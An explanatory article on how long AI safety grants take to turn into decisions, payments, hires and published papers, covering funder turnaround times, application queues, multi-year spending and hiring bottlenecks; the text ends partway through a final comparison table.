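# How long AI safety funding takes to become hires, fellowships and publications

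## The dates between a funding decision and a published result

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. People in the field disagree about what else it covers. Its largest funder, Open Philanthropy (called Coefficient Giving since 2025), has funded much work on "alignment", which its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* defines as building systems that are more capable than their designers and still reliably try to do what those designers intended. The *Documentation* for the database kept by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University group that counts scientific papers, uses a wider definition that also includes work on robustness, unwanted bias and explainability. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that some people in the field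 criticise the wider definition and others welcome it.

Much of the AI safety work outside the AI companies depends on grants, which funders give for a stated purpose and do not expect back. A fellowship supports one person for a fixed period of research or training. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers. The program also offered graduate students a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research.

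The field grew from a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that the yearly number of AI safety papers rose 312% between 2018 and 2023, with an especially large jump in 2023. That jump may be a reaction to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, and GPT-4, which followed in March 2023. Because research takes time, the 2023 papers could equally have come from money that funders approved before the public had seen either system. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that itself recruits people into the field, credits both the rise of language models and deliberate recruitment and training, but does not say how much each contributed.

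Dates can partly settle whether AI safety output in 2023 reflects decisions made in 2021 and 2022 or a reaction to ChatGPT and GPT-4. For example, a grant approved in April 2022 was not a response to ChatGPT, which was released that November.

### One grant from idea to database

The example below follows a professor at an American university who wants to hire one researcher for a two-year project. The dates are invented, but most are close to those of real programmes.

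| Event | Date | Months from decision |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | September 2021 | −7 |
| Application | January 2022 | −3 |
| Decision | April 2022 | 0 |
| Payment | June 2022 | 2 |
| Announcement | August 2022 | 4 |
| Job advert | September 2022 | 5 |
| Start of work | January 2023 | 9 |
| Preprint | October 2023 | 18 |
| Acceptance by a conference | May 2024 | 25 |
| Entry in a database | February 2025 | 34 |

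The first three rows follow a request for proposals (RFP) from Open Philanthropy. In August 2021 it used a forum post, *Provide feedback on Open Philanthropy's AI alignment RFP*, to ask researchers for comments on a draft. The forum user abergal (2021) posted the finished version, *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, on 28 October. Applications closed on 17 January 2022, after a one-week extension, and Open Philanthropy expected to make its final decisions by late March. Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for grants Open Philanthropy recommends, names 24 recipients in *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* and gives the award date as April 2022, eight months after the draft.

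The decision date is the day the funder approves the grant. It is the natural date to use when asking what the funder was responding to. The money arrives later. In 2024 the median American university waited 50 days between formal approval and payment, according to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*. This payment is called the disbursement, and a funder may make it all at once or in instalments. The commitment is the full sum promised. A funder often records it in one year, although the lab spends it over several. Our professor's whole grant therefore counts as 2022 funding, while most of the researcher's salary is paid in 2023 and 2024.

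The amount committed can also change after the award. Open Philanthropy's page of the same title once listed the April 2022 awards at $14,459,002. The Good Ventures page, whose amount was updated in May 2025, lists $16,604,737 under the same award date. A total for "2022 funding" added up from such pages therefore depends on when they were checked.

The timing of announcements varies more. A grant's page usually appears after a few months, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. Staff have to draft a public description, and the grant's investigator has to approve it. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* lists two other causes of delay: a backlog of pages, and grantees who want to hold the news for a press release. Some grants never get a page. Funders can also announce a programme before they choose the grants, as OpenAI did with its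 $10 million grants programme in December 2023.

In the imaginary case, ChatGPT appears after the job advert and before the researcher's first day, so the funder can't have been reacting to it. The paper might partly be a response to it, because a researcher who starts in January 2023 on a broadly worded grant can decide in March to study GPT-4. We therefore can't use the date of the funding decision to work out when anyone had the idea for the paper.

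A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before peer review, or without it. Conference acceptance comes months later, and databases add the paper later still. ETO warns that the most recent two years of its data may be materially incomplete, and its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes a 2026 update that extends the counts only to 2024. When ETO finds several years for one paper, it uses the earliest, so our professor's paper would enter the database in 2025 but count towards 2023.

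As far as anyone can tell, real papers by recipients of the April 2022 awards took about as long as the imaginary one. David Bau of Northeastern University was a recipient, and in October 2023 his lab posted a preprint by Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, which thanks Open Philanthropy without naming a grant. Open Philanthropy had also given Bau's research a second grant, of $562,128 over two years, and its *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* dates the lab's previous support to November 2022. The gap is 18 months counting from April 2022 and 11 months counting from November 2022.

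Samuel Bowman of New York University was another recipient. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* came out in November 2023, 19 months after the award. Its acknowledgements credit Open Philanthropy's support of Bowman, as well as Eric and Wendy Schmidt, the US National Science Foundation and OpenAI, which gave free use of its models. Nobody outside the lab can say which of them supported which month of work. This matters less than it might for the 2023 question, because April 2022 was well before ChatGPT's release and November 2022 ended on the day of the release. These two papers happen to be easy to trace, and they can't represent the thousands that ETO counts.

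### How two people date the same growth two years apart

Suppose funders approve a hundred grants like the professor's in spring 2022, after approving ten the year before. One analyst adds up grants by decision date and concludes that the field took off in 2022, before ChatGPT. Another counts conference papers and concludes that it took off in 2024, well over a year after ChatGPT. Both have accurate data, but they took their dates from different rows of the table.

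Published counts show a milder version of this. ETO's count of safety papers jumps in 2023, while in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a tally of accepted papers at three large machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), the share of safety papers climbs most steeply between 2023 and 2024. Part of the difference may be that ETO goes by a paper's earliest year and the tally goes by acceptance. For example, OpenAI released *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) in December 2023, and it appeared again in conference proceedings dated July 2024. The choice of date need not explain the whole gap, because ETO's rise is in the number of papers while the conference figure is a share of all acceptances, and the two may use different definitions of safety.

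### Routes from money to output

The professor's grant took one route from money to paper. Other routes go through a team inside an AI company, an existing nonprofit, a new organisation, a short fellowship or a doctorate. They differ in speed mainly because they require different things to be in place before anyone can start work.

A company already has staff, computers and a payroll, so it can move people onto a new problem without a grant. On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people, drawn from the company's previous alignment group and from elsewhere in the company. The team's first paper, presented in OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), came out on 14 December, a little over five months later. The work may have taken longer than those dates suggest, since people who already worked on alignment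 could have begun the research before the team was announced.

Announced resources may also never arrive in full. OpenAI promised the same team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, but half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to that.

An existing nonprofit can usually pay new staff as soon as it finds them, so its main delay is hiring. The same is largely true of an established university lab hiring a postdoctoral researcher. A new organisation has to find founders, register and open a bank account before it can advertise a job. Short fellowships take people in cohorts, so money that arrives just after one cohort starts goes unused until the next.

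Doctorates are the slowest to start, because most departments admit students once a year. If a funder approves a studentship in April, after the department has made its offers for the autumn, the student may not start until the autumn of the following year. The first paper comes some time after that, and the degree takes years. Funding approved on the same day through different routes can therefore lead to some papers within months and others five years later.

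### Lag, and why its average is not enough

A lag is the time between two dated events in this sequence, so the term means little unless both events are named. For the professor's grant, the lag is 18 months from decision to preprint, nine months from start of work to preprint, and 25 months from decision to conference acceptance.

Lags differ from project to project. Across many projects, the lag distribution shows what share of the eventual output has appeared after six months, a year, two years and so on. Three invented grants illustrate it.

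| Grant | Decision | Preprint | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2021 | July 2023 | 30 |
| B | January 2022 | January 2023 | 12 |
| C | January 2022 | January 2025 | 36 |

A third of this output appears within 12 months of the decision, two thirds within 30, and all of it within 36.

There are two ways to collect such lags. The forward lag runs from a set of decisions to whatever they later produce. For the 2022 decisions, grants B and C, it averages 24 months. The backward lag runs from a year's output back to the decisions behind it. For the 2023 preprints, which came from grants A and B, it averages 21 months. A funder who wonders when this year's grants will produce results needs the forward lag, while the 2023 question is about the backward one.

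The distinction is standard in epidemiology, where researchers study the delay between infection and symptoms. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) recommends working forwards and correcting for cases that are not yet complete. Grant data need the same correction, because somebody who checked the 2022 grants at the end of 2023 would have seen only grant B's preprint and might have reported a lag of 12 months.

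Backward lags have a different problem: they shrink when numbers are growing. *Estimation in emerging epidemics* (2018) explains that a growing epidemic has many more recent infections than old ones, so looking backward finds too many short intervals. The same happens with grants. Suppose half of all grants yield a paper after one year and half after three, so the average forward lag is two years. If the number of grants doubles annually, from 10 in 2020 to 40 in 2022, the papers published in 2023 are 20 quick ones from 2022 grants and 5 slow ones from 2020 grants. Their average backward lag is 1.4 years, even though the research has not sped up. A survey that asked researchers who published in 2023 when their funding was approved would therefore make the pipeline look faster than it is.

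The average lag also doesn't show how many of the preprints of 2023 came from funding decisions made after ChatGPT's release. Suppose funders approve the same number of grants every month. If every project takes exactly two years from decision to preprint, all the preprints of 2023 come from decisions made in 2021, and none of those decisions can have been a response to ChatGPT. If half the projects take six months and the other half take three and a half years, the average is still two years, but about 29% of the preprints of 2023 come from decisions made after the release. Charniga and colleagues advise researchers to report a measure of spread alongside the mean or median for every delay.

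ChatGPT was released 13 months before the end of 2023, and GPT-4 a little over nine months before. Any 2023 preprint that took longer than 13 months from decision to publication therefore began with a decision made before ChatGPT's release. The five-month lag for OpenAI's new team fits within that window, but the 18-month lag for the professor's grant does not. How much of the field's 2023 output could have been a response to ChatGPT depends on how much of it came through routes that take about a year or less.

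## How long funders take to decide and pay

Funders could take from a few days to most of a year to decide and pay, depending on the funder, how complicated the grant was and, in some cases, how far off the next deadline was. A researcher who got a project idea from ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had 13 months to publish before the end of 2023. If the project needed a grant, that time had to cover getting the money, doing the work and writing the paper.

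### From first contact to payment

Most grants from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, don't start with an application. Its staff find most grantees themselves, and a grant usually begins when the staff member investigating it arranges a conversation. When it was called Open Philanthropy, the funder explained that it rarely asked for formal proposals and preferred to start with a one-hour call. This saves grantees a lot of writing, but many grants made outside open calls for proposals have no application date from which to measure a lag.

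The investigation comes next and is usually the longest stage. The investigator asks what the grantee wants to do, what it would cost and what might go wrong. Coefficient Giving says this typically takes one to three months, or four to six months for complex or multi-year grants. Older guidance from Open Philanthropy gave a wider range, from a week or less for some small or urgent grants to nine months or more for some large or complicated ones.

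Approval has two steps. Senior staff first give "conditional approval", often within a week or two. The funder then recommends the grant to an outside body that holds the money, such as Good Ventures, which does the legal checks and gives formal approval. The date of conditional approval is effectively the decision date, because over 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have gone through. The outside body could in principle refuse a grant, but most of those that didn't go through were ones the grantee asked to cancel or postpone.

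How soon the money arrives depends on the recipient. For 2024, Coefficient Giving reports median times of 22 days for individuals and American nonprofits, 40 for foreign nonprofits, 50 for American universities and 76 for foreign universities. The 2023 medians were within a few days of these where the categories match. Grants to universities and foreign organisations take longer because they need more legal checks and more people have to agree on the details. Open Philanthropy said its grants team generally could not process a payment in under five business days, even in urgent cases.

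An American nonprofit typically gets paid about two to four months after a funder starts its investigation, and a university abroad after about four to six months. These totals are rough because they add the medians for separate stages, and that sum may not equal the median for the whole process.

A grant approved in the few months after ChatGPT's release wasn't necessarily a reaction to it, because investigations typically take one to three months. Suppose a funder approved a grant in mid-January 2023, six weeks after the release. If the investigation took that long, the funder and the researcher began discussing the project between early October and early December, quite possibly before the release.

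### Fixed rounds and rolling applications

Some funders collect applications until a deadline and judge them together. This lets them compare projects directly and lets busy assessors set aside a few weeks for the work, but applicants have to wait until the deadline for review to start. If ideas occur to people evenly through the year, that wait averages half the gap between rounds, which is three months with two rounds a year and six weeks with four.

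The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has usually held two funding rounds a year, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. For its 2026 main round, SFF set a deadline of 22 April and expected to announce its recommendations in September, about five months later. Anyone who missed the deadline could at best apply to the next round, which had no date when the *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* came out. The timetable was shorter in 2021, when *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* listed a deadline of 23 August and SFF planned to distribute the money at the end of November.

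Lightcone Commons, a new funder in 2026, uses SFF's assessment method but aims to make it less work for everyone and to hold four rounds a year. It set a deadline of 23 August for its first round and planned to make recommendations on 23 October. If it keeps to this schedule, applicants would wait an average of about three and a half months from having an idea to getting an answer, including the wait for the next deadline. With two rounds a year and SFF's 2026 review time, the average would be about eight months.

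Rolling applications remove the wait for a deadline. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) had a closing date of 15 April, but staff assessed applications as they came in, so people who applied early would hear early. Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest, and the funder aimed to reply within two weeks. It then hoped to decide within roughly two months of the application. For a small grant, a fuller description and a short video call would probably be enough, while larger grants needed more discussion. The funder would pay only once the legal checks were complete. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months, mostly in grants of $50,000 to $5 million.

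Manifund, founded in 2023, posts proposals publicly and gives budgets to individuals, called regrantors, who can each fund a project without asking a committee. A grant can go through in days. Most of the grants are small, though. In 2025, Manifund distributed about $6 million through 234 grants, an average of roughly $26,000.

### What a surge of applications does to the wait

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes small grants, many of them to individuals, has tried both fixed rounds and rolling applications. In 2020 it held three rounds, with around 50 applications in each. A new chair took over in February 2021 and let people apply at any time. The chair believed this brought in good projects that other funders would have missed, but it also gave the fund's managers many separate deadlines to track. Most of them worked on the fund for three to ten hours a week alongside another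 job.

Applications then rose about fourfold.

| Period | Applications | Grants | Value of grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | about $1.3 million |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | about $9.1 million |

Most of the second period came before ChatGPT's release, although the totals don't show when in the period the applications arrived. Some of the later applicants were looking for money after the FTX Future Fund collapsed in November 2022. Anyone who applied because of ChatGPT therefore joined a queue that was probably already long.

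The fund's median response time was 29 days from January 2022 to April 2023, while its mean response time over its whole history was 54 days. A few very slow cases can raise the mean without changing the median. If nine applicants each wait 29 days and a tenth waits 279, the median is 29 and the mean is 54. The fund's gap probably has a similar cause, since its chair acknowledged that a small number of applications had taken a very long time. Complicated legal questions can delay a case for months, and a fault in the software that tracked applications did so at least once. The two figures also cover different periods, which may explain some of the gap.

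Average waits for recent applications can understate how long funders take to decide. EA Funds, which runs the LTFF, once gave the average turnaround across its funds as 14 days for people who had applied in the previous 30 days, and 25 days for the previous 90. An applicant pointed out that nobody who applied in the past 30 days can have waited longer than 30 days. This undercount, called right-censoring, arises when recent cases have not had time to finish. The applicant suggested looking only at applications at least three months old and reporting how many were still unanswered, which is close to the correction epidemiologists recommend.

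A simple formula connects the wait to the size of the queue. Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961, applies to any queue that is neither growing nor shrinking over the long run:

backlog = arrival rate × average wait

At 878 applications a year, about 2.4 arrive every day. If each stays open for an average of 54 days, about 130 (2.4 × 54) are open on a typical day. This is an illustration, because the arrival rate is from 2022–23 and the wait is an all-time average. The estimate seems about right, as EA Funds at one point reported over 100 open LTFF applications. The calculation uses the mean wait rather than the median because an application that takes nine months to decide is open for all nine. Using the median of 29 days would give only about 70.

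At the 2020 rate of 211 applications a year, the same 54-day wait would leave only about 31 applications open at a time. So to keep the wait constant, the fund's part-time managers had to handle four times as many open applications at once and close them at four times the rate.

The wait gets longer when a fund receives more applications than it can decide. A fund that receives 60 applications a month, decides 60 and has 60 open has an average wait of one month. If arrivals rise to 73 a month for a year and the staff stay the same, the backlog grows by 13 a month and reaches 216. Somebody who applies then waits 216 ÷ 60, or 3.6 months, if the staff take applications in order. The wait stays at 3.6 months after arrivals fall back to 60, because the fund is deciding only as many applications as it receives. To clear the backlog, it has to hire people, spend less time on each application or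 reject more of them after a quick look.

A burst of public interest in AI safety can slow funding in the months right after it, when an observer would look for a quick response.

### Promised times and actual times

Many of the figures above are targets that funders published before a round began. The table separates these from times that somebody measured afterwards.

| Funder | Period timed | Length | Kind of figure |
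|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 call | Application to decision | About two months | Target |
| Open Philanthropy, 2021 call | Deadline to award date | About three months | Actual dates |
| Coefficient Giving, 2024 | Formal approval stage to payment | 22 to 76 days, depending on the grantee | Measured medians |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2022–23 | Application to response | 29 days | Measured median |
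| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 | Deadline to recommendations | About five months | Target |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | Deadline to recommendations | Two months | Target |
| Manifund | Proposal to grant | Days | Funder's description |

Funders sometimes miss their targets. Open Philanthropy's 2021 call slipped from late March to April 2022. SFF usually took two to three months to answer, according to Manifund, but one year it took about five months to decide on Manifund's own application while SFF was changing its procedures. Lightspeed Grants, which Tallinn also funded, was meant to be fast. One applicant got an answer within a week but was still waiting for the cheque two months later. The programme also announced its main grants later than planned, largely because the organisers were waiting for their donor to decide how much money would be available.

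The rows of the table are also hard to compare because they cover different periods. SFF's five months leave out the wait for the deadline, and the LTFF's 29 days leave out payment. None of these funders publishes the time an applicant cares about, which runs from having a plan to having the money.

### Coefficient Giving speeds up

The most recent figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The funder's staff expect very powerful AI sooner than they used to, so they have cut steps out of the grant process and shortened investigations. A typical grant now needs one person's sign-off besides the investigator's. In one case, staff took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up an institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety.

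Twelve days is much faster than the one to three months that Coefficient Giving has described as typical for the investigation alone. But the funder chose this case to show how fast it can be, and hasn't published an average for 2026. The 12 days also don't include payment, which takes further time after approval. Much of that time depends on the outside bodies that do the legal checks.

Funding has grown even faster than the process for awarding it. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

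Grants have become larger, so a sixfold rise in money in two years doesn't require six times as many investigations. The funder made most of its grants above $20 million for work on global catastrophic risks, which includes AI, in 2026. The biggest in AI safety is $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is almost as much as all the AI safety commitments of 2024. Even so, the funder says its main constraint is staff time.

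Lags measured on grants from 2022 or 2024 will therefore probably be too long for 2026 grants, at least at the decision stage. The lag in the 12-day case is probably too short for estimating when funders started considering the grants behind 2023 papers.

### Committed money and spent money

Two of the 2026 grants may take years to be spent. Coefficient Giving staff recommended over $70 million across two years for Redwood Research, a technical lab that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, and $68 million across three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. A total by award year would count the full amount, about $138 million, in 2026.

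If both grants began on 1 September 2026 and both organisations spend the money evenly, Redwood would have spent a sixth of its 24-month grant by the end of the year, and Epoch a ninth of its 36-month grant.

| Year | Redwood ($ million) | Epoch ($ million) | Together ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 11.7 | 7.6 | 19.2 |
| 2027 | 35.0 | 22.7 | 57.7 |
| 2028 | 23.3 | 22.7 | 46.0 |
| 2029 | 0 | 15.1 | 15.1 |

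About $19 million of the $138 million, or 14%, would be spent in the year of the award. The start date and the even spending are both assumptions.

In *Science, Interrupted*, Tham (2020) used university payment records to track spending on multi-year grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Spending rose during the first year, stayed fairly level and then fell steadily in the last year. If AI safety grants follow the same pattern, Redwood and Epoch would spend less than $19 million by the end of 2026. But both already have staff to pay, and part of Epoch's money renews earlier support, so they may start spending faster than a new biology project.

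In the same study, Tham compared labs whose renewal arrived more than 30 days late with labs that had no such gap. Among labs with a single major grant, those with a late renewal spent 26% less in an average month over the two years around the expiry date, and 94% less in the worst month. Their spending began to fall before the old grant expired and took about nine months after expiry to recover. Labs with several major grants kept their spending stable. The delays weren't random, since the funder may have renewed the labs it thought best first, and the estimates for publications were too imprecise to show whether output fell. But an AI safety group that depends on one funder looks more like a lab with a single major grant, and it has to apply for its next grant long before the current one ends. With a one-year grant and a six-month wait for a decision, it would have to apply halfway through,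 with results to show by then.

When a funder's commitments are growing quickly, they are well above what its grantees spend on research in the same year. If Coefficient Giving made all its grants on 1 July and each was spent evenly over two years, a quarter of each year's commitments would be spent in the same year, half in the next and a quarter in the year after. With commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and $1 billion in 2026, spending in 2026 would be about $468 million, less than half the amount committed that year.

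A tally of grants awarded in 2023 leaves out work funded that year by older grants. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* notes that Open Philanthropy's yearly totals vary because of large multi-year grants, such as $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. That grant counts entirely towards 2021, but if spent evenly, it would have paid for about $2.2 million of work in 2023.

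### Which date goes into a grant database

Outsiders who want to measure these lags depend on the dates that funders publish. 360Giving, a British charity, maintains a common format for grant data. Its *Reference* defines the award date as the day the funder decided to make the grant. The format has separate fields for the amount awarded, the amount paid so far, and the planned and actual start and end of the work. Of these fields, only the award date and the amount awarded are compulsory, so a funder can follow the standard and still leave out everything about payment and spending.

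AI safety's main funders publish little about the timing of their grants beyond the award date. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025), a typical entry, lists a grant of £1,268,000 (about $1.65 million) to a research centre in London, awarded in March 2025, but gives no payment date or spending period. The Good Ventures database also has only one date column, "Date of Award", which gives the month and year. Since conditional approval, formal approval and payment can be weeks apart, the listed month could be off by a month or two. That hardly matters for a five-year grant, but it could make a grant from the end of 2022 appear to fall before ChatGPT's release when it came after, or the reverse.

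The Ford Foundation, which funds work in many other fields, approved the grant recorded in *Coalition for a Prosperous America Education Fund* (2025) in November 2025, for a period running from September 2025 to February 2027. The funded period began two months before approval, so the lag from approval to start is negative. An analyst who had only the approval date would assume that the period began afterwards.

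Entries also appear late. Coefficient Giving's usually take a few months, as the previous section described. EA Funds replaced its long, slow written reports with a database, and in *EA Funds has a public grants database* it promises to add new entries soon after payment. Some LTFF grants never appear because the fund no longer requires grantees to accept public reporting. Copies of the data can lag behind the originals. A user of a separate site, described in *EA Grants Database*, noticed that it listed no Coefficient Giving grants after September, although the funder's own pages had newer ones. The site's developer fixed this after someone pointed it out.

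These delays can distort funding trends. In October 2024, *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) counted $28 million of grants for technical AI safety in Open Philanthropy's public database for the year so far. At that pace, the full-year total would have been less than $40 million, but the funder now puts its 2024 commitments at $168 million. Much of the difference may be because the larger figure also includes security and field-building. Some of it probably comes from grants that the funder made late in the year, posted late or never posted. The same analysis projected that funding for technical work other than evaluations, which test what AI systems can do, would be over 80% lower in 2024 than in 2022. Because several months of grants may have been missing from the database, nobody outside the funder could tell in October how much of the projected decline was real.

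## From money to a working research team

A grant for a new researcher produces nothing until the researcher starts work. Our imaginary professor advertised the job five months after the funder's decision, and the researcher started four months after that. AI safety organisations rarely publish such dates, so the best measurements of hiring times come from audits of the British civil service.

### The stages of a hire

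An organisation first has to decide what the new person will do, who will manage them and what the job pays. Nobody seems to have measured how long this takes in AI safety. This planning can begin before the money arrives, but small organisations often can't risk advertising the job that early. When Apollo Research, a London group that tests whether AI systems deceive people, launched in 2023, it planned to hire only after closing a $1.4 million funding gap.

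After advertising a technical post, the UK AI Security Institute, a research body inside the government, asks applicants for a CV and a short statement. According to its *Careers* page, they then face one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews. The institute gives no timetable for these stages.

Selection also takes up existing staff's time. GovAI, which researches how to govern AI, has advertised for someone to help run its hiring rounds. The duties listed in *Hiring Associate* include sending a work test (a sample of the job) to 50 candidates and chasing the colleagues who have to grade it. Arcadia Impact, a London nonprofit, tested 50 applicants for a new research team, paying them about $200 each to spend four hours writing a research proposal (Draganov and Robertson, 2026, *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team*). That comes to about $10,000 and 200 hours of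 applicants' time. If two people each spent half an hour on every proposal, grading would take another 50 hours. Draganov, who leads the team, thought the work test and references alone would have measured research ability about as well as the full process did.

Job adverts usually give a date for only one end of a hiring round. GovAI's *Hiring Manager* (2025), for example, lists a deadline of 17 August 2025. To calculate the full lag, an outsider would also need to know when the organisation made an offer and when the new hire started.

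For government jobs, the National Audit Office's *Civil service workforce* (2023) gives an average of 100 days from publishing an advert to completing basic checks on the recruit. Department averages ranged from 84 to 122 days. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Servants* (2024), a parliamentary answer, gives lower figures for recruitment rounds that finished between April and June 2024, with departments' medians for most grades ranging from 25 to 69 days. Some of the difference may come from using medians instead of averages.

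Security vetting can add months to hiring. In the only five of 16 departments that could give auditors comparable figures, vetting took an average of 52 days for the lowest of the three main clearances, 59 for the middle one and 171 for the highest. The AI Security Institute sponsors visas for technical staff, and some of its posts need no vetting. But recent arrivals to the UK normally can't take the posts that do, because the two lower clearances usually require at least two years of recent UK residence and the highest usually requires ten.

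The recruit may also have to work a notice period. If the checks take 100 days and the recruit then gives three months' notice, more than six months pass between the advert and the first day. A middle-level clearance would extend this to about eight months, unless the vetting happens during the notice period. The professor's four months would suit someone who can leave quickly, such as a student finishing a doctorate. No organisation appears to publish data on notice periods or visa delays in AI safety.

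Sought-after candidates may not wait that long. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) says that leading AI specialists normally go from application to starting work in one week. That figure reflects candidates' expectations rather than a measured average, and it leaves no time to work a notice period. The expectation explains why the institute asked the Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, for help in 2024. The Commission let the institute fill some posts without the usual open competition, on agreed conditions such as holding both technical and behavioural interviews.

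Apollo Research (2024) reported after its first year that new employees were typically ready to contribute to its main projects within one or two weeks of starting. Finishing a project takes much longer, though, and there seem to be no published averages for the time from a researcher's first day to their first result.

### Why money sits unspent

The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) is a British government unit that tries to make the civil service more efficient. It doesn't work on AI safety, but it also has to recruit AI specialists on government pay. It spent £5 million of its £12 million budget in the year to March 2025, according to Fudzilla's *UK’s AI ‘hit squad’ can’t hire enough staff* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report. The responsible department blamed the underspending mainly on recruitment delays. Trendall (2024) reported in *AI unit grows to more than 40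 staff after move to DSIT* that the unit had just over 40 staff in September 2024, ten months after its launch. Nine months later it had 46, against a promised 70.

A large budget doesn't help much with hiring if the employer can't pay individuals enough. Staff below the senior leaders at the AI Security Institute can earn up to £145,000 a year, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there, so the institute depends on finding people who will accept a very large pay cut.

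Nonprofits with uncertain funding can't safely promise two years of work when they have only one year of money. Apollo Research says it lost candidates to industry partly because it could not make firm offers quickly enough. It also deliberately leaves some money unspent, aiming to hold at least six months of spending in reserve.

Other obstacles are internal. MATS Research, whose fellowship supplies many of the field's recruits, found that some larger organisations had the capacity to grow but could not get permission for more posts. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring, reports that a missing head of operations can hold up several research hires, but it found no systematic data on how often this happens.

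### Who supervises the newcomers

Three organisations that train people for AI safety work or help them find jobs have asked employers whom they struggle to hire. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. *Survey results*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, is based on responses from 38 people who run organisations in the field. BlueDot, which teaches introductory courses, spoke to more than ten hiring managers for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*.

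| Survey | Respondents | Hardest people to find |
|---|---|---|
| MATS Research | 23, mostly in technical work | Senior researchers who can supervise others |
| 80,000 Hours | 38 leaders | Chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know AI |
| BlueDot | More than 10 hiring managers | People who can lead work independently |

None of these surveys used a random sample. Each organisation chose whom to approach, and each has an interest in hearing that employers want trained people. The surveys also don't include how long posts stayed empty, so we can't use them to estimate how many months a shortage of supervisors adds.

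MATS Research gives the clearest account of how the shortage of senior researchers slows hiring. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring drops, even when there is money for more. Organisations therefore look for people who need little supervision and rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust. Several leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey said that a short course or fellowship can be enough preparation for people who are talented or have one to three years of relevant experience, but they excluded technical research jobs, which were the main subject of the MATS interviews. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also reports a shortage of senior researchers, but it relies so much on MATS's publications that it adds little independent evidence.

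A shortage of supervisors can delay hiring even after funding arrives. Suppose an organisation has four experienced researchers and gets money for 24 posts, including theirs. Each experienced researcher can take on two newcomers a year, and a newcomer counts as experienced after one year.

| | Experienced | Newcomers | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the grant | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| First year | 4 | 8 | 12 |
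| Second year | 12 | 12 | 24 |

Half the posts stay empty in the first year, even if there are plenty of suitable applicants. In the second year, the 12 experienced people could take on 24 newcomers, but there is money for only 12 of them.

The table is calculated as if newcomers could start on the day the money arrives. If hiring the first eight takes four months, the team reaches 12 in month four and 24 in month sixteen. Over the first two years, the grant would pay for 48 person-years of work, but the organisation would use about 29, leaving nearly 40% of the salary money unspent.

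Team growth depends most on how quickly people learn to supervise. If newcomers need two years, and each experienced person can supervise only two at a time, the team stays at 12 throughout the second year and reaches 24 in the third. The figures of two newcomers and one year are illustrative, since MATS Research doesn't specify how many people a senior researcher can mentor.

Hiring four more experienced researchers at the start would remove the delay, because eight experienced people could take on 16 newcomers and fill all 24 posts in the first year. This helps explain why employers compete so hard for senior staff. But if the four come from another AI safety organisation, that organisation loses the capacity to train eight newcomers, and the field as a whole may not grow any faster.

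AI coding tools could change these numbers. Google DeepMind's safety team says in a hiring notice that some of its posts don't require an experienced researcher, and that it mostly cares how productive applicants are with strong coding agents. But people MATS Research interviewed said that senior engineers get much more from these tools, and that junior engineers often accept bad code that someone later has to rewrite. If that is typical, the tools raise the output of experienced staff without making newcomers much easier to supervise.

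### Four ways to build a team

Teams in four kinds of organisation took quite different times to assemble, and each of them started the clock at a different point.

| Organisation | Start of the clock | Team | First public results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company (OpenAI's Superalignment team) | Team announced, July 2023 | Partly existing staff | 5 months |
| Established nonprofit (Arcadia Impact) | Team-building begins, 2026 | 8 people in about 4 months | Research had only just begun |
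| New organisation (Apollo Research) | Launch, May 2023 | 8 people named at launch | 5 months |
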